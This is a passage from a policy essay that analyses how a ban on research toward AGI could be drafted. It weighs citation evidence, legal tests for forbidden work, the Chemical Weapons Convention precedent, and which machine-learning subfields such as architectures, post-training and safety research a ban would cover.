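Studies of patents do try to count the earlier work. *The Dual Frontier* (Ahmadpoor and Jones, 2017) traced citations among 4.8 million American patents and 32 million research papers. A paper that a patent cites is at distance one. A paper that no patent cites, but that a paper at distance one cites, is at distance two, and so on. The study found that 80% of papers with at least one citation connect to a later patent through such a chain, and that 61% of patents connect back to a paper. Linked papers and patents are typically two to four steps from the nearest document of the other kind. Computer science is among the fields closest to patents, and mathematics is among the furthest.

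The 80% figure gives the critics less support than it first seems to, because it doesn't establish that nearly all research anyone notices ends up contributing to technology. Citation chains multiply quickly. If a patent cites one paper and every paper cites 30 others, up to 27,000 papers lie four steps from the patent. Most of them probably contributed nothing that the inventor needed. Even a direct citation is uncertain evidence. *Linking Science and Industry* (2025) repeats earlier researchers' warning against treating such citations as clear signs that knowledge moved from the paper to the invention, and notes that most patents cite only other patents.

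The differences between fields seem more informative than the total. A result in mathematics usually passes through several other papers before it reaches an invention, while a result in computer science passes through fewer. At each of those papers, somebody might notice what is happening. *The citation impact of social sciences and humanities upon patentable technology* (2020) cites evidence that patents in emerging fields refer to scientific work more often than patents in older fields do, so the average for all patents may understate how much AI draws on outside research.

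Patent data also help show whether important ideas can be recognized early. Ahmadpoor and Jones found that papers directly cited by patents have more influence within science too, so scientific prominence is some guide, but it is a poor guide to individual papers, at least in medicine. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) reports little overlap between the papers that patents cite most and the papers that other papers cite most. Patents cited some papers heavily only after years of citing them little or not at all. A regulator who watched only the most prominent research would miss many papers that patents later cite heavily.

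Two American studies from the 1960s worked backward from finished technologies, asking experts which research had made them possible, and reached nearly opposite results.

*Project Hindsight* (Sherwin and Isenson, 1967) describes a Defense Department study of the history of 20 weapons systems. The study teams identified about 700 research events, mostly since 1945, that had contributed to the systems. They classed 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Only 0.3% were basic science not directed towards a practical need. The National Science Foundation then funded a study called *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), known as TRACES. Its researchers traced five innovations, including the video recorder and the contraceptive pill, back through about 340 events. They found that about 70% of the events were research with no practical mission, 20% were research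 with one, and 10% were development.

Each sponsor got the answer that suited it. The Defense Department wanted to know whether its research money was producing weapons, and the National Science Foundation exists largely to pay for basic research. Both studies also relied on experts to decide what counted as an event. But much of the disagreement comes from how far back they looked. TRACES went back 50 years or more and found that research with no mission was most common 20 to 30 years before the innovation. Hindsight went back only about 20 years, so it would have missed most of that research.

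Both views could therefore be right over different periods. In the last years before a technology works, most contributions come from people trying to build it, and a narrow ban would cover their work. Over several decades, contributions from people with other aims also add up.

### Stopping an idea on its way to AGI

These ideas took a long time to reach general-purpose AI, which suggests a reply to the critics. A ban does not have to recognise an important idea when it first appears. Byte-pair encoding did nothing for AGI until somebody adapted it to language and then built it into a general model. A government could leave Gage alone, and perhaps the translation researchers too, and forbid the later step of using such methods to improve general-purpose AI. Nobody would have to predict where an idea will lead, because by that stage the researcher knows what the method is for.

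This reply rejects the critics' assumption that publication is the last chance to act. It works well for Gage's case, where regulators enforcing a ban would have had more than 20 years to intervene, but less well for the Transformer, where they would have had only one year.

Adapting an idea is hard to police because it can take very little compute. Barnett estimates that the byte-pair experiments took 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, on hardware with about a fortieth of an H100's capacity. A single H100 at its rated speed could repeat them in two and a half hours. OpenAI trained its first GPT for a month on eight chips, all much slower than an H100. Both jobs fit easily within the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored, so inspectors counting chips would have missed them. At this stage, a ban would have to deter companies from funding the work and journals from publishing it.

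Testing an idea at scale is much easier to detect. GPT-3, the 2020 model that convinced many people of the Transformer's power, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Under MIRI's draft, that run would have been below the threshold for an outright ban but far above the threshold for monitoring. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the largest gains grow with scale, the most valuable methods are also the ones that most need a large trial. Monitoring large runs would work less well for a method like byte-pair encoding, which anyone can copy from a paper and which also helps small models.

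The ban would also let unused ideas accumulate. If a country left the treaty after ten years, its developers could try everything published in the meantime, much as the LessWrong writer gw believes OpenAI did with two years of its own postponed research. The ban would have delayed the danger but made its return more sudden.

### What unclear cases do to a ban

Laws often divide things that shade into one another, so the lack of a clean line does not mean that a ban must cover everything, as critics conclude. People mature gradually, but countries still set an age of majority, and it works because most people are plainly on one side or the other. Research has plain cases too. Any ban worth having would cover a team at an AI company that designs a cheaper way to train general language models. A number theorist proving a theorem about primes is outside, and so is a hospital comparing two existing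 programs that read X-rays. The weather researcher is somewhere between them.

This seems enough to answer the fourth step as critics usually put it, since doubt about the weather researcher is no reason to ban the number theorist. It is a much weaker answer to the third step, because Gage's article was about as clear a case of harmless research as anyone could find, and its idea still ended up in language models. A legislature could write a definition with hardly any doubtful cases and still let important ideas through.

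When penalties are as severe as those in the American and British bills, unclear cases would also stop research that the ban does not forbid. A researcher who risked a long prison sentence would avoid any work that might be covered, and her university's lawyers would be just as cautious. The weather service might drop work on optimizers altogether.

### How much leakage a ban could survive

The third step also treats any leak as a failure, while a ban may only need to slow progress down. At the 3-fold yearly rate that MIRI assumes, a requirement of 10²⁴ FLOP falls to 10²² in 4.2 years. Suppose a research ban stops most algorithmic progress, and let s be the share that continues, measured on a logarithmic scale. The time becomes

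T = log 100 / (s × log 3)

By the same reasoning, the last column of the table shows how many years of ordinary progress a single 7.2-fold jump, MIRI's figure for the Transformer, would replace.

| Share of progress that continues | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP becomes 10²² | Years lost to one 7.2-fold jump |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.2 years | 1.8 |
| Half | 8.4 years | 3.6 |
| A quarter | 16.8 years | 7.2 |
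| A tenth | 41.9 years | 18 |

Even a ban that let a quarter of progress through would make the cap last four times as long, which is a strong reason not to demand a perfect boundary. But the last column shows that the more a ban slows ordinary progress, the more years a single breakthrough from outside it would shorten the cap by.

Nobody knows what the share would be. As a crude illustration, the fall to 10²² would take about 47 years if the share matched the 9% of events that Hindsight's teams classed as science, and six years if it matched the 70% that the TRACES researchers traced to work with no mission. Neither percentage is an estimate for AI, and both come from counting events rather than measuring gains, but a government would be choosing its policy with roughly that range of uncertainty.

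The critics have two good rejoinders. The first is that a halt as long as the one MIRI wants would give ideas from distant fields time to reach AI research. Byte-pair encoding took 22 years to get from file compression to translation, and the TRACES researchers found lags of similar length. New work in distant fields hardly matters for a three-year pause, but it might matter a great deal for a 30-year halt.

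But the same lags weaken the case for a broad ban. If ideas take 20 or 30 years to reach AI, most of those that would arrive in the first two decades of a halt have already been published. Banning new research in statistics or neuroscience would not affect them. A government that banned all of computer science would do enormous harm and would still have to stop people from adapting published ideas to AI.

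The other objection is that those lags may shrink. Someone had to know about both compression and translation before byte-pair encoding could move between them, and few people read across fields like that. AI systems can search old papers for promising methods and test them on small models. At rated speed, 16 H100s could run about 150 experiments a day of the size that Barnett estimates for byte-pair encoding. Automating this research would make adaptation easy to do and hard to detect, and nobody would have to publish the results. This seems the more serious of the two objections, because a ban that acts late depends on people continuing to adapt methods slowly and mostly in the open.

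The critics are right that some advances would get past a research ban, and that a researcher's stated aim is a poor guide to what her work will make possible. A government that adopted a ban would also need to keep lowering its compute cap. But the critics have not shown that the ban must cover computer science in general. That would follow only if a few such advances were enough to defeat the ban and if ideas could be stopped only at their source. The evidence favours restricting the later stages of research, when methods are adapted to general-purpose AI and tried at scale. This would cover more of computer science than of mathematics, whose results usually need more steps before they can be used in such systems.

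## Choosing the test that decides what is forbidden

A law that leaves distant fields alone and restricts only work that adapts methods to general-purpose AI must still specify what makes a project illegal. The test could be the researcher's purpose, field or technique, the kind of system she produces, the effect of her result, or the scale of her experiment. All six tests would cover an AI company that openly tries to build AGI with large training runs. But they differ widely in which other people they would cover and in the evidence an investigator would need.

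### What the researcher is trying to do

A purpose test could forbid anyone to do research with the aim of creating AGI. In *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (2024), the blogger Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt) suggested three such offences, which were writing an AGI, paying someone whose job description explicitly mentions making AGI, and conspiring to write one. He admits to knowing roughly nothing about policy, but none of the five to ten people he had asked had considered the question, including some who had thought about policies to reduce the danger from AGI.

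Benson-Tilsen answers the objection that nobody can define "trying to write an AGI" by pointing out that criminal law already depends on states of mind. A killing, for example, is murder only if the killer meant to kill and had no reasonable belief that his own life was in danger. Conspiracy is a closer comparison. If a company were founded to build a nuclear bomb and blow up a city, Benson-Tilsen presumes that the authorities would shut it down well before it smuggled any uranium, even if its staff said they were only doing mathematics on a whiteboard.

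The comparison with murder is the weaker of these, because a murder investigation starts with a body. Under a purpose test for AGI, only intent would separate a crime from ordinary work, and an investigator would have to find it in emails, job advertisements and pitches to investors. That would be easy today because, as Scher and colleagues point out, many AI companies openly say they want to surpass humans at all cognitive tasks. It would be much harder a year into a ban, when no company would use the term "AGI". Benson-Tilsen foresees developers who say they are building only a "generalist scientist tool-AI", good at thinking but bad at acting on its own.

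The test also misses everyone who contributes to AGI by accident, including the weather researcher. The people it wrongly covers are mostly harmless, such as a student who announces that he will build AGI on his laptop. Its main advantage is that honest researchers can tell before they start whether their work is legal, because they know their own aims.

In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025), a lawyer replies to Benson-Tilsen that courts can tolerate vague definitions of ordinary crimes because a wrong verdict does not end civilisation. The lawyer expects companies to work around a vague AGI ban as multinationals work around tax law, and thinks they might get away with 80% of what it was supposed to stop. The lawyer wants strict liability (liability regardless of intent) for anyone who crosses a precise threshold, as in nuclear arms control, which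 sets limits of 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium.

This argument rests partly on the expectation that a ban would rely on fines, which companies could treat as a business expense. Under the American and British bills, violators would face prison instead, so there would be less incentive to work close to the limit of what is allowed. The nuclear comparison has a deeper problem, because physics sets a minimum amount of plutonium for a bomb, while nobody knows of a comparable minimum for the compute a dangerous AI needs. The value of a precise threshold therefore depends on the schedule for lowering it.

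### How the Chemical Weapons Convention handles purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, had to deal with substances that are both weapons and industrial ingredients. Armies used phosgene and hydrogen cyanide in the First World War, and chemical companies still make commercial products from them. The treaty defines every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for making one, as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion, a term unrelated to general-purpose AI.

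Unlike Benson-Tilsen's offences, which cover only work with a forbidden aim, the Convention bans everything done without a permitted aim. It also lets inspectors check a claimed purpose, because the types and quantities of the chemicals must fit it. For example, a laboratory that claims to study antidotes could justify a few grams of nerve agent but not a tonne. In *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, the OPCW calls this requirement the principle of consistency.

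Three lists, called schedules, accompany the criterion. OPCW's *The "Science for Diplomats" Annex on Chemicals* (2019) sets out how states decide what goes on them:

- **Schedule 1** is for chemicals that have served as weapons or pose a high risk of it, and that have little or no peaceful use, such as sarin.
- **Schedule 2** is for chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large quantities, such as thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas.
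- **Schedule 3** is for chemicals that have been weapons or could help make them, but that industry may produce in bulk, such as phosgene.

Inspectors use the schedules to decide where to look, but the schedules do not define a chemical weapon. A poison that appears on none of them is still illegal if somebody intends to use it as a weapon. Without that general criterion, the Novichok nerve agents would have been legal for the treaty's first 23 years. The Soviet Union developed them during the Cold War, and in 2018 an attacker used one against the former spy Sergei Skripal in England. Member states added them to Schedule 1 in November 2019, the first additions since the treaty began, according to Chemistry World. The change took effect on 7 June 2020 (OPCW notice). Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* reports that Russia objected until the other states accepted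 additions of its own.

An AI version might forbid research on training methods except for permitted purposes such as medicine and weather forecasting, as long as the experiments fit the purpose. That would make it harder for an AI company to use a weather group as cover, because the group would have to explain why it was testing its optimizer on language models.

The analogy with chemicals fails once a method is published. Inspectors can weigh a chemical and lock it up, but a method has no quantity, and a single copy of a paper is enough for everyone to use it. Under the Convention, a factory that makes a Schedule 1 chemical as an unavoidable by-product does not count as a weapons plant if the chemical is at most 3% of its output and the factory accepts inspection. A limit like this could not apply to the weather researcher's optimizer, because the optimizer cannot be divided into a large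 harmless part and a small dangerous one.

### Naming a field or a technique

A legislature could avoid questions about intent by naming a field: "No one may do research in machine learning." An investigator would have to prove only that a project belongs to the field, and could point to the project's methods, the journal that published it and the department that paid for it.

This test is the easiest to understand, which could make it easier to enforce. In *Constructing and coordinating around complex boundaries* (2025), Benson-Tilsen argues that people enforce a norm together only when each knows what it covers and knows that the others know it too. Even a slightly more complicated rule could make that shared knowledge much harder to reach, and each exception encourages other groups to lobby for their own. Benson-Tilsen offers no formal model and says the effect may hold only in some circumstances.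 It still seems plausible for a research ban, because journals, universities and funders would do most of the daily enforcement.

A test based on research field is simple to apply, but it makes very large errors. It would ban most AI research in medicine, including work that could never contribute to a general system, and it would have missed the article on file compression that introduced byte-pair encoding. Researchers could also relabel much of machine learning as statistics or signal processing, and the test would lose its main advantage, simplicity, if investigators had to argue about which field the work belongs to.

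A technique test is narrower: "No one may develop new architectures, optimizers or training algorithms for neural networks." To apply it, an expert would have to read the paper or the code and match it to a list. *Article II*, the definitions article of a model treaty that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a longer list of methods that developers use to create frontier models. It also covers ways of splitting text, ways of spreading a training run over many chips, and the selection and generation of data. Including data is sensible, since Patel and Han found that better data contributed more than better methods in their small-scale experiments.

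However, the list leaves out methods that do not change a trained model's numbers, such as prompting (wording a request well). Scher and colleagues want a ban to cover better ways of running a finished model as well. The list also comes with a warning that people may create new methods, and a court could hardly convict someone for using a technique the law had not named. The test would still cover the weather researcher's work from her first day, because every version of the list includes optimizers.

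### Confining a system to one domain

A law could instead judge research by what it builds, and forbid any research that produces an AI system able to perform a wide range of unrelated tasks. The essay Keep the Future Human, by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, takes roughly this approach. Aguirre would forbid systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy until developers can guarantee the systems are secure, and would allow narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. But the essay describes its categories as points on a continuum, so someone would have to decide which systems count as narrow.

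A regulator could decide what is forbidden in several ways. It could require each developer to declare one specific task and reject any task as broad as predicting text. It could confine a model's training data, inputs and outputs to one subject. Or it could have outsiders copy the system into another domain and ban it if it works well there. The copying test is the most objective, but it would make the rule apply to methods rather than systems. It would ban the weather researcher's optimizer and any new statistical method that works on more than one kind of data.

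All of these rules depend on how finely a regulator divides tasks. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) favours specialised systems but shows that generality is hard to define. The use of a language model that translates messages on a social media site could be described as "social media", "translation" or "predicting the next piece of text", and the model looks less general with each description. The paper also discusses a leaked document in which OpenAI and Microsoft treated a system as general if it earned hundreds of billions of dollars. By that measure, Google's advertising software is probably more general than any language model.

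El-Mhamdi and his co-authors settle on counting the tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform. This test is better but would be easy to game. They note that a language model could offer users a single function, predicting the next piece of text, and would then be specialised by a literal count. A regulator would have to count what people can achieve with that function, which brings back the original question.

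The European Union has already run into this problem with its AI Act. The Act defines a general-purpose model partly as one "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). It also requires "significant generality". In *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), Technology's Legal Edge complains that the EU's guidelines leave that term undefined. The guidelines offer a substitute that is easier to check. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video (PPC Land, *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*). Weather models are among the examples that probably don't qualify.

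That substitute works tolerably for paperwork requirements, where the European Commission's *General FAQ* can promise a case-by-case assessment, but it is less suitable for defining a crime. EU rules are also unusually precise by international standards. Schwab and colleagues found that three quarters of the binding legal instruments in their survey did not define general-purpose AI, and that prohibitions on what people do with AI were nearly four times as common as prohibitions on what a system can do. A drafter who chose this test would have few working examples to copy.

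*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that general-purpose systems are poor targets for regulation because their many uses share no single regulatory goal, so rules for them tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". This seems right about consumer protection or medical safety. The objection is weaker against an AGI ban, because the ban has a single goal and generality is the feature that causes concern.

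The larger weakness is that much of the research a ban needs to cover produces no system to test. An investigator can test a finished model on varied tasks, but can't do the same with an optimizer or a paper on data selection. The test also treats a student's small, weak language model as a greater concern than a powerful narrow model.

### Judging the result or the size of the experiment

An effect test best matches the purpose of a research ban: "No one may do research whose result would make AGI substantially easier to build." The lawyer who answered Benson-Tilsen warns against defining the banned research by its ultimate outcome, such as human extinction, because the law could then apply only once it was too late. A fall in the compute needed for training happens much earlier, and an investigator can measure it by training models with and without the new method.

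The gain from a method would still be hard to measure. Some methods save more compute at larger scale, so a small trial may understate the effect, while a large trial is the kind of experiment the ban is meant to prevent. Researchers could also stay under the limit by splitting an advance into smaller ones. If the law forbade methods with gains above 1.5-fold, five papers with gains of 1.2-fold each would all be legal, but together they would cut the compute needed about 2.5-fold if the gains multiply. The test would also catch the weather researcher, and it would miss advances whose importance nobody recognises for years.

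A scale test, by contrast, sets a clear limit, such as "No one may run an experiment that uses more than 10²² FLOP." An investigator needs only records from the chips to check compliance. But the test would have missed at least two thirds of the innovations that Barnett catalogued, and it would also block large narrow models, including some in medicine and climate research.

### Six projects under six tests

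Applying the model rules above to six invented but realistic projects shows where they conflict.

- An AI company that says it wants to build AGI develops a cheaper pretraining recipe for language models, with test runs of 10²³ FLOP.
- The weather researcher develops her optimizer.
- A university builds a model that predicts protein structures. It has a new architecture designed around the geometry of molecules, and training takes 3 × 10²² FLOP, or about three weeks on 16 H100s at their rated speed.
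- A group of hospitals invents a way to train a shared diagnostic model on patient records that never leave each hospital.
- Neuroscientists map the connections between the cells of a mouse's brain.
- Mathematicians build a library of proofs that a computer can check.

| Project | Purpose | Field | Technique | Kind of system | Effect | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining recipe | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
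| Weather optimizer | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Protein model | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Hospital records | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Unclear | Allowed |
| Mouse brain map | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear | Allowed |
| Proof library | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear | Allowed |

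The tests of purpose and kind of system give the same answers here only because the AI company admits its aim. If it claimed to want only a better coding assistant, a purpose test might not cover its work, but a test based on the kind of system still would. Only the effect test gives unclear answers. The brain map might one day lead to a better way for machines to learn, and AI companies might train models on the proofs, but the neuroscientists and mathematicians cannot know whether either will happen.

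The weather optimizer is legal under half of the tests, those that depend on the researcher's own project (her aim, her product and her computers), and illegal under the other half, which depend on the method. A ban could allow her work and forbid only its later use in language models, but that use is hard to detect. Forbidding her work would be more reliable, but it would mean worse storm warnings.

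The tests also split evenly on the protein model, but this case seems much easier. Its architecture is built around molecules and would probably do little for a language model, and nearly everyone who proposes a ban wants to keep systems like it. Scher and colleagues' draft explicitly encourages AI for drug discovery. The three tests that forbid the model rely on surface features: it is machine learning, it is new and it is large. A licence for large application-specific runs would correct the scale test's mistake at little risk. Field and technique tests would need to exempt the whole category, and AI companies would try to qualify for the exemption.

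The hospitals have the most sympathetic purpose of all, but their method may be more dangerous than the optimizer. If computers in different buildings can train one model together, a developer might be able to avoid using a large cluster that inspectors would notice. The MIRI draft would restrict distributed training methods that allow ASI development outside monitored facilities. Whether the hospitals' method does that depends on whether it still works for models thousands of times larger, and no hospital would have a reason to find out. A purpose test would not address this question, while an effect test would require an answer that the hospitals could not give before starting work, and perhaps not afterwards either.

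### Combining tests

Since each test fails in different cases, a drafter will probably want more than one. Joining two tests with "and" narrows the ban and gives researchers more certainty, while joining them with "or" widens it and makes its coverage harder to predict.

If the law forbids only work that both makes AGI easier to build and uses more than 10²² FLOP, the pretraining recipe is the only one of the six projects it stops. The hospitals, neuroscientists and mathematicians are below the limit, so they don't need to guess about the effects of their work. But most of the research that Barnett catalogued was also below the limit, so the law would allow that too. If either condition is enough, the ban also stops the optimizer and the protein model, and leaves the other three projects in doubt.

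One compromise is to require only large projects to seek a ruling, and to base that ruling on the research's likely effect. Officials could still stop a small project later if its method turned out to be dangerous. They might not hear of a method until it was already public, but most researchers would not have to predict the future of AI before running an experiment.

Another combination keeps the purpose test and adds a presumption. The law could name institutions, such as every company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and presume that their research on training methods aims at AGI unless they prove otherwise. Prosecutors would not have to refute the story about the coding assistant. Such a presumption would probably have covered the Transformer, which came mostly from Google, even though its inventors were working on translation. It would not cover new companies or university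 groups, and staff could leave a listed company to continue their research elsewhere. It would also burden good work inside the listed companies, which would include DeepMind, the developer of AlphaFold.

*Article II* of the model treaty bases its presumption on conduct instead. Anyone who develops AI beyond the treaty's limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". This is fairer to researchers, who can avoid the presumption by staying below the limits, and it applies equally to newcomers. But it doesn't cover experiments small enough to stay below the limits, so prosecutors would still have to prove intent in those cases from evidence such as emails.

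The Chemical Weapons Convention's combination of permitted purposes, consistency checks and lists seems the most promising of these for people like the weather researcher. She would be safe as long as her experiments matched her job, and officials could list a technique for closer inspection without making all work on it a crime. Researchers who study learning in general would be less certain of what was allowed, because they have no application to name. The arrangement is also the most complicated, which counts against it under Benson-Tilsen's argument about shared norms. But Benson-Tilsen allows that a community can follow complicated rules if it delegates them to a trusted body, as chemists have in effect done with the OPCW.

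A drafter can also attach different penalties to different tests. Prison is easier to justify when people can tell beforehand whether they would be breaking the rule, so purpose and scale are better tests for crimes. Effect is a better basis for an order than for a conviction. Under such a law, the weather researcher would commit no crime by inventing her optimizer. If officials then found that it made language models much cheaper to train, they could forbid her to publish it, but the weather service could keep using it for its own forecasts.

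## Sorting machine learning and computer systems research

A research ban would affect machine learning more than any other field. Hospitals, banks and weather services use many of the same methods as developers of language models, so a drafter has to decide for each kind of work whether to ban it, allow it under monitoring or leave it unrestricted. The case for a ban is strongest where the work makes general-purpose models more capable and few people need it for anything else. Few subfields meet both conditions throughout, so most of the useful distinctions are between kinds of work within a single subfield.

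### Architectures and pretraining

An architecture, such as the Transformer, is the arrangement of calculations inside a model. A better architecture lets a model learn more from the same training compute, which directly weakens a compute cap.

A small change to a model's design can improve its performance. A Transformer contains many attention heads, units that control how much each piece of text draws on the pieces before it. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave each head a gate, which multiplies the head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 and can almost switch it off. The team, mostly from the Chinese company Alibaba, compared some 30 variants on models with up to 15 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They measured perplexity, or how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 6 is like choosing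 among six equally likely options. The best gate lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76. A version that added only 1.6 million parameters reached 5.79, while adding 400 million parameters in the ordinary way reached only 5.96.

Many protein, weather and image models also use Transformers, so their builders benefit from this kind of work. But they can usually adopt designs that others have tested on language, and during a halt they could still use every design published so far. The case for a ban is therefore strongest for new architectures and pretraining methods that researchers develop or test on general-purpose models. Designs built around the structure of one subject, such as the geometry of molecules, could remain legal.

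Inspectors who watch only large training runs would miss much of the banned work. For example, each of Alibaba's shorter runs on the 15-billion-parameter model took about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below MIRI's monitoring threshold of 10²². This estimate uses the common rule of thumb that training takes six FLOP per active parameter per training token.

### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

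Reinforcement learning scores a model's behaviour and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers use it to control robots and cooling systems. AI companies use it in post-training, for example by giving a language model thousands of mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. Such training helps explain why OpenAI's o3 was far more capable than GPT-4o despite a similar pretraining loss.

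A law that banned "reinforcement learning" by name would cover cooling systems controlled by it. New post-training methods for general-purpose models are a much better target, and a compute cap may restrain research on them less than it restrains pretraining research. Barnett notes that post-training has generally used much less compute than pretraining, so post-training experiments may also need less compute, though he warns that this may change as companies spend more on reinforcement learning.

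Other methods improve a finished model by spending more compute on each answer. The model may reason at length before replying, or make several attempts and keep the best. Suppose it solves a hard programming problem in one attempt out of ten, and an automatic test can recognise a correct program. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

P = 1 − 0.9ᵏ

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 65% in ten attempts and 96% in 30. A cap on training doesn't prevent this gain, because the model's weights don't change. The case for a ban is strong where a new method uses repeated attempts to make a general model solve harder problems. Monitoring seems more suitable for research that only makes the same answers cheaper, since every company that runs an AI service wants it and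 it saves electricity. The two kinds of research are hard to separate, though, because a developer who can get answers at half the price can afford twice as many attempts.

### Data, practice environments, scaling studies and evaluation

Data may matter more than any of these methods, if Patel and Han's small-scale results hold for larger models. Hospitals, libraries and linguists all collect and clean data, and no government could sensibly ban that. But few of them need techniques for choosing which trillions of words will make a general model more capable, so a ban could cover those techniques without restricting data collection.

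Practice environments, simulated workplaces in which a model acts and a program scores the result, are easier to single out. A company that builds hundreds of them to train general-purpose agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) is doing work with few other uses, so the case for banning that work is strong.

Unfortunately, a practice environment can also be used as a test. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses 40 tasks in a simulated shop to test how well models do their jobs. A program inspects the state of the shop to decide whether the model succeeded. A developer who used those scores in training would turn the test into a practice environment.

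Evaluation should still be mostly unrestricted, because buyers and regulators need it, and the people enforcing a ban would too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists tests for unexplained gains in capability as one way to detect secret research at AI companies. A regulator could reduce the risk by asking evaluators to publish their results but withhold large sets of automatically scored tasks.

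Scaling studies, such as Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of LSTMs and Transformers, are harder to classify. They let companies predict how a method would perform in a larger model before training it. This helps companies choose among ideas, since many that do well in small experiments scale poorly, according to industry practitioners whose views Scher reports. Few people outside AI development can use the results, and that would normally favour a ban.

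However, a regulator who has to keep lowering a compute cap needs similar studies to know how far to lower it. Monitored studies whose results go to the regulator first would provide that information, with some risk of leaks.

### A genome model that doubles as a language model

Exempting application-specific AI is safe only if the methods used to build it contribute little to general models. Evo 2, a model trained to predict the next letter in DNA sequences, is a good test of that condition.

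*Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale* (Ku, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes the architecture behind it, StripedHyena 2. Most of its distinctive layers are convolutions, which combine each letter with others according to a learned pattern. A few attention layers look up particular letters far away. The team started from Hyena, a 2023 design for language models, adapted it while working on genomes, and presented the improved version as an architecture for language models. OpenAI's Greg Brockman co-authored the paper as an independent researcher.

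The method therefore moved from language to biology and was then offered back to developers of language models. The team reports that, with 40 billion parameters, the new design trains 1.2 to 2.9 times faster than an optimized Transformer. In tests on smaller models, the best mix of layers reached a perplexity of 2.83 on DNA, compared with 3.09 for attention alone and 4 for random guessing among the four letters.

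It is uncertain how much of this would help a general model. Ku and colleagues say the design is especially good at data read one byte at a time, while most language models read larger pieces of text. They advise others to test the mix of layers again for each new domain, and acknowledge that earlier hybrids struggled to replace Transformers. The better predictions might not carry over to ordinary text without new experiments, which a ban could forbid. The speed probably would, because it depends on how the calculations fit the chip, not on what the data represents.

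Exempting application-specific AI is thus reasonable for the genome model but too permissive for the architecture. A regulator could license the model and review the architecture before publication. Without a licence, MIRI's thresholds would block the model as well, because training its 40 billion parameters on 9 trillion DNA letters takes roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the draft's limit.

### Why safety research is the hard case

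Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might end a halt once the field has a multi-year record of solving its problems. A ban that stopped alignment research would then have no planned end. But some of the most successful alignment work has also made AI more capable.

The clearest example is training on human preferences. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them working on safety, developed it in 2017 as a way to teach goals that nobody could write down as a formula. People compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A separate model learns to give each answer a score, r, that predicts their choices:

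P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores two points higher than answer B, the formula predicts that people will choose A 88% of the time. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce higher-scoring answers.

A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Preference training taught models to follow instructions and refuse many harmful requests. In OpenAI's InstructGPT experiments of 2022, people preferred the answers of a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The preference-trained models also made fewer false and toxic statements. ChatGPT, released later that year, used the same approach.

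It would be difficult to separate safety from usefulness in preference training, since a model that understands what its user wants is both safer and more useful. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) recounts a stronger argument that because people prefer intelligent assistants, training a model to satisfy their preferences partly trains it to be intelligent.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models, seems further from capability research, but its findings can guide new designs. In 2023 researchers described "attention sinks", in which attention heads concentrate on the first piece of a text almost regardless of what it is. Later analyses attributed this to the requirement that a head's attention add up to 100%, which means the attention must go somewhere even when nothing in the text is useful to that head.

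Alibaba's gate gives such a head another option, because the gate can reduce the head's output to almost nothing. In Qiu and colleagues' ungated model, an average of 46.7% of attention went to the first piece of text. The gate reduced this to 4.8%, and the gated models scored over 10 points higher on a test with long passages. The team set out to study gates in general, so the earlier findings probably did more to explain the improvement than to inspire it. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) then added a gate specifically to reduce attention sinks.

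This is a fairly weak argument against exempting interpretability, because the 2023 work was meant to help models handle long streams of text and was not safety research in the usual sense. But it does show that knowing how a model works can help someone build a better one.

### What safety benchmarks measure

Ren and colleagues found that many safety tests for AI models mostly measure general capability. A rule allowing any research that improves scores on these tests could therefore allow research that makes models more capable.

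The researchers combined the results of about two dozen chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model, weighting the tests to capture as much of the difference between models as possible. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark, where a higher score always means safer behaviour. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

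| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
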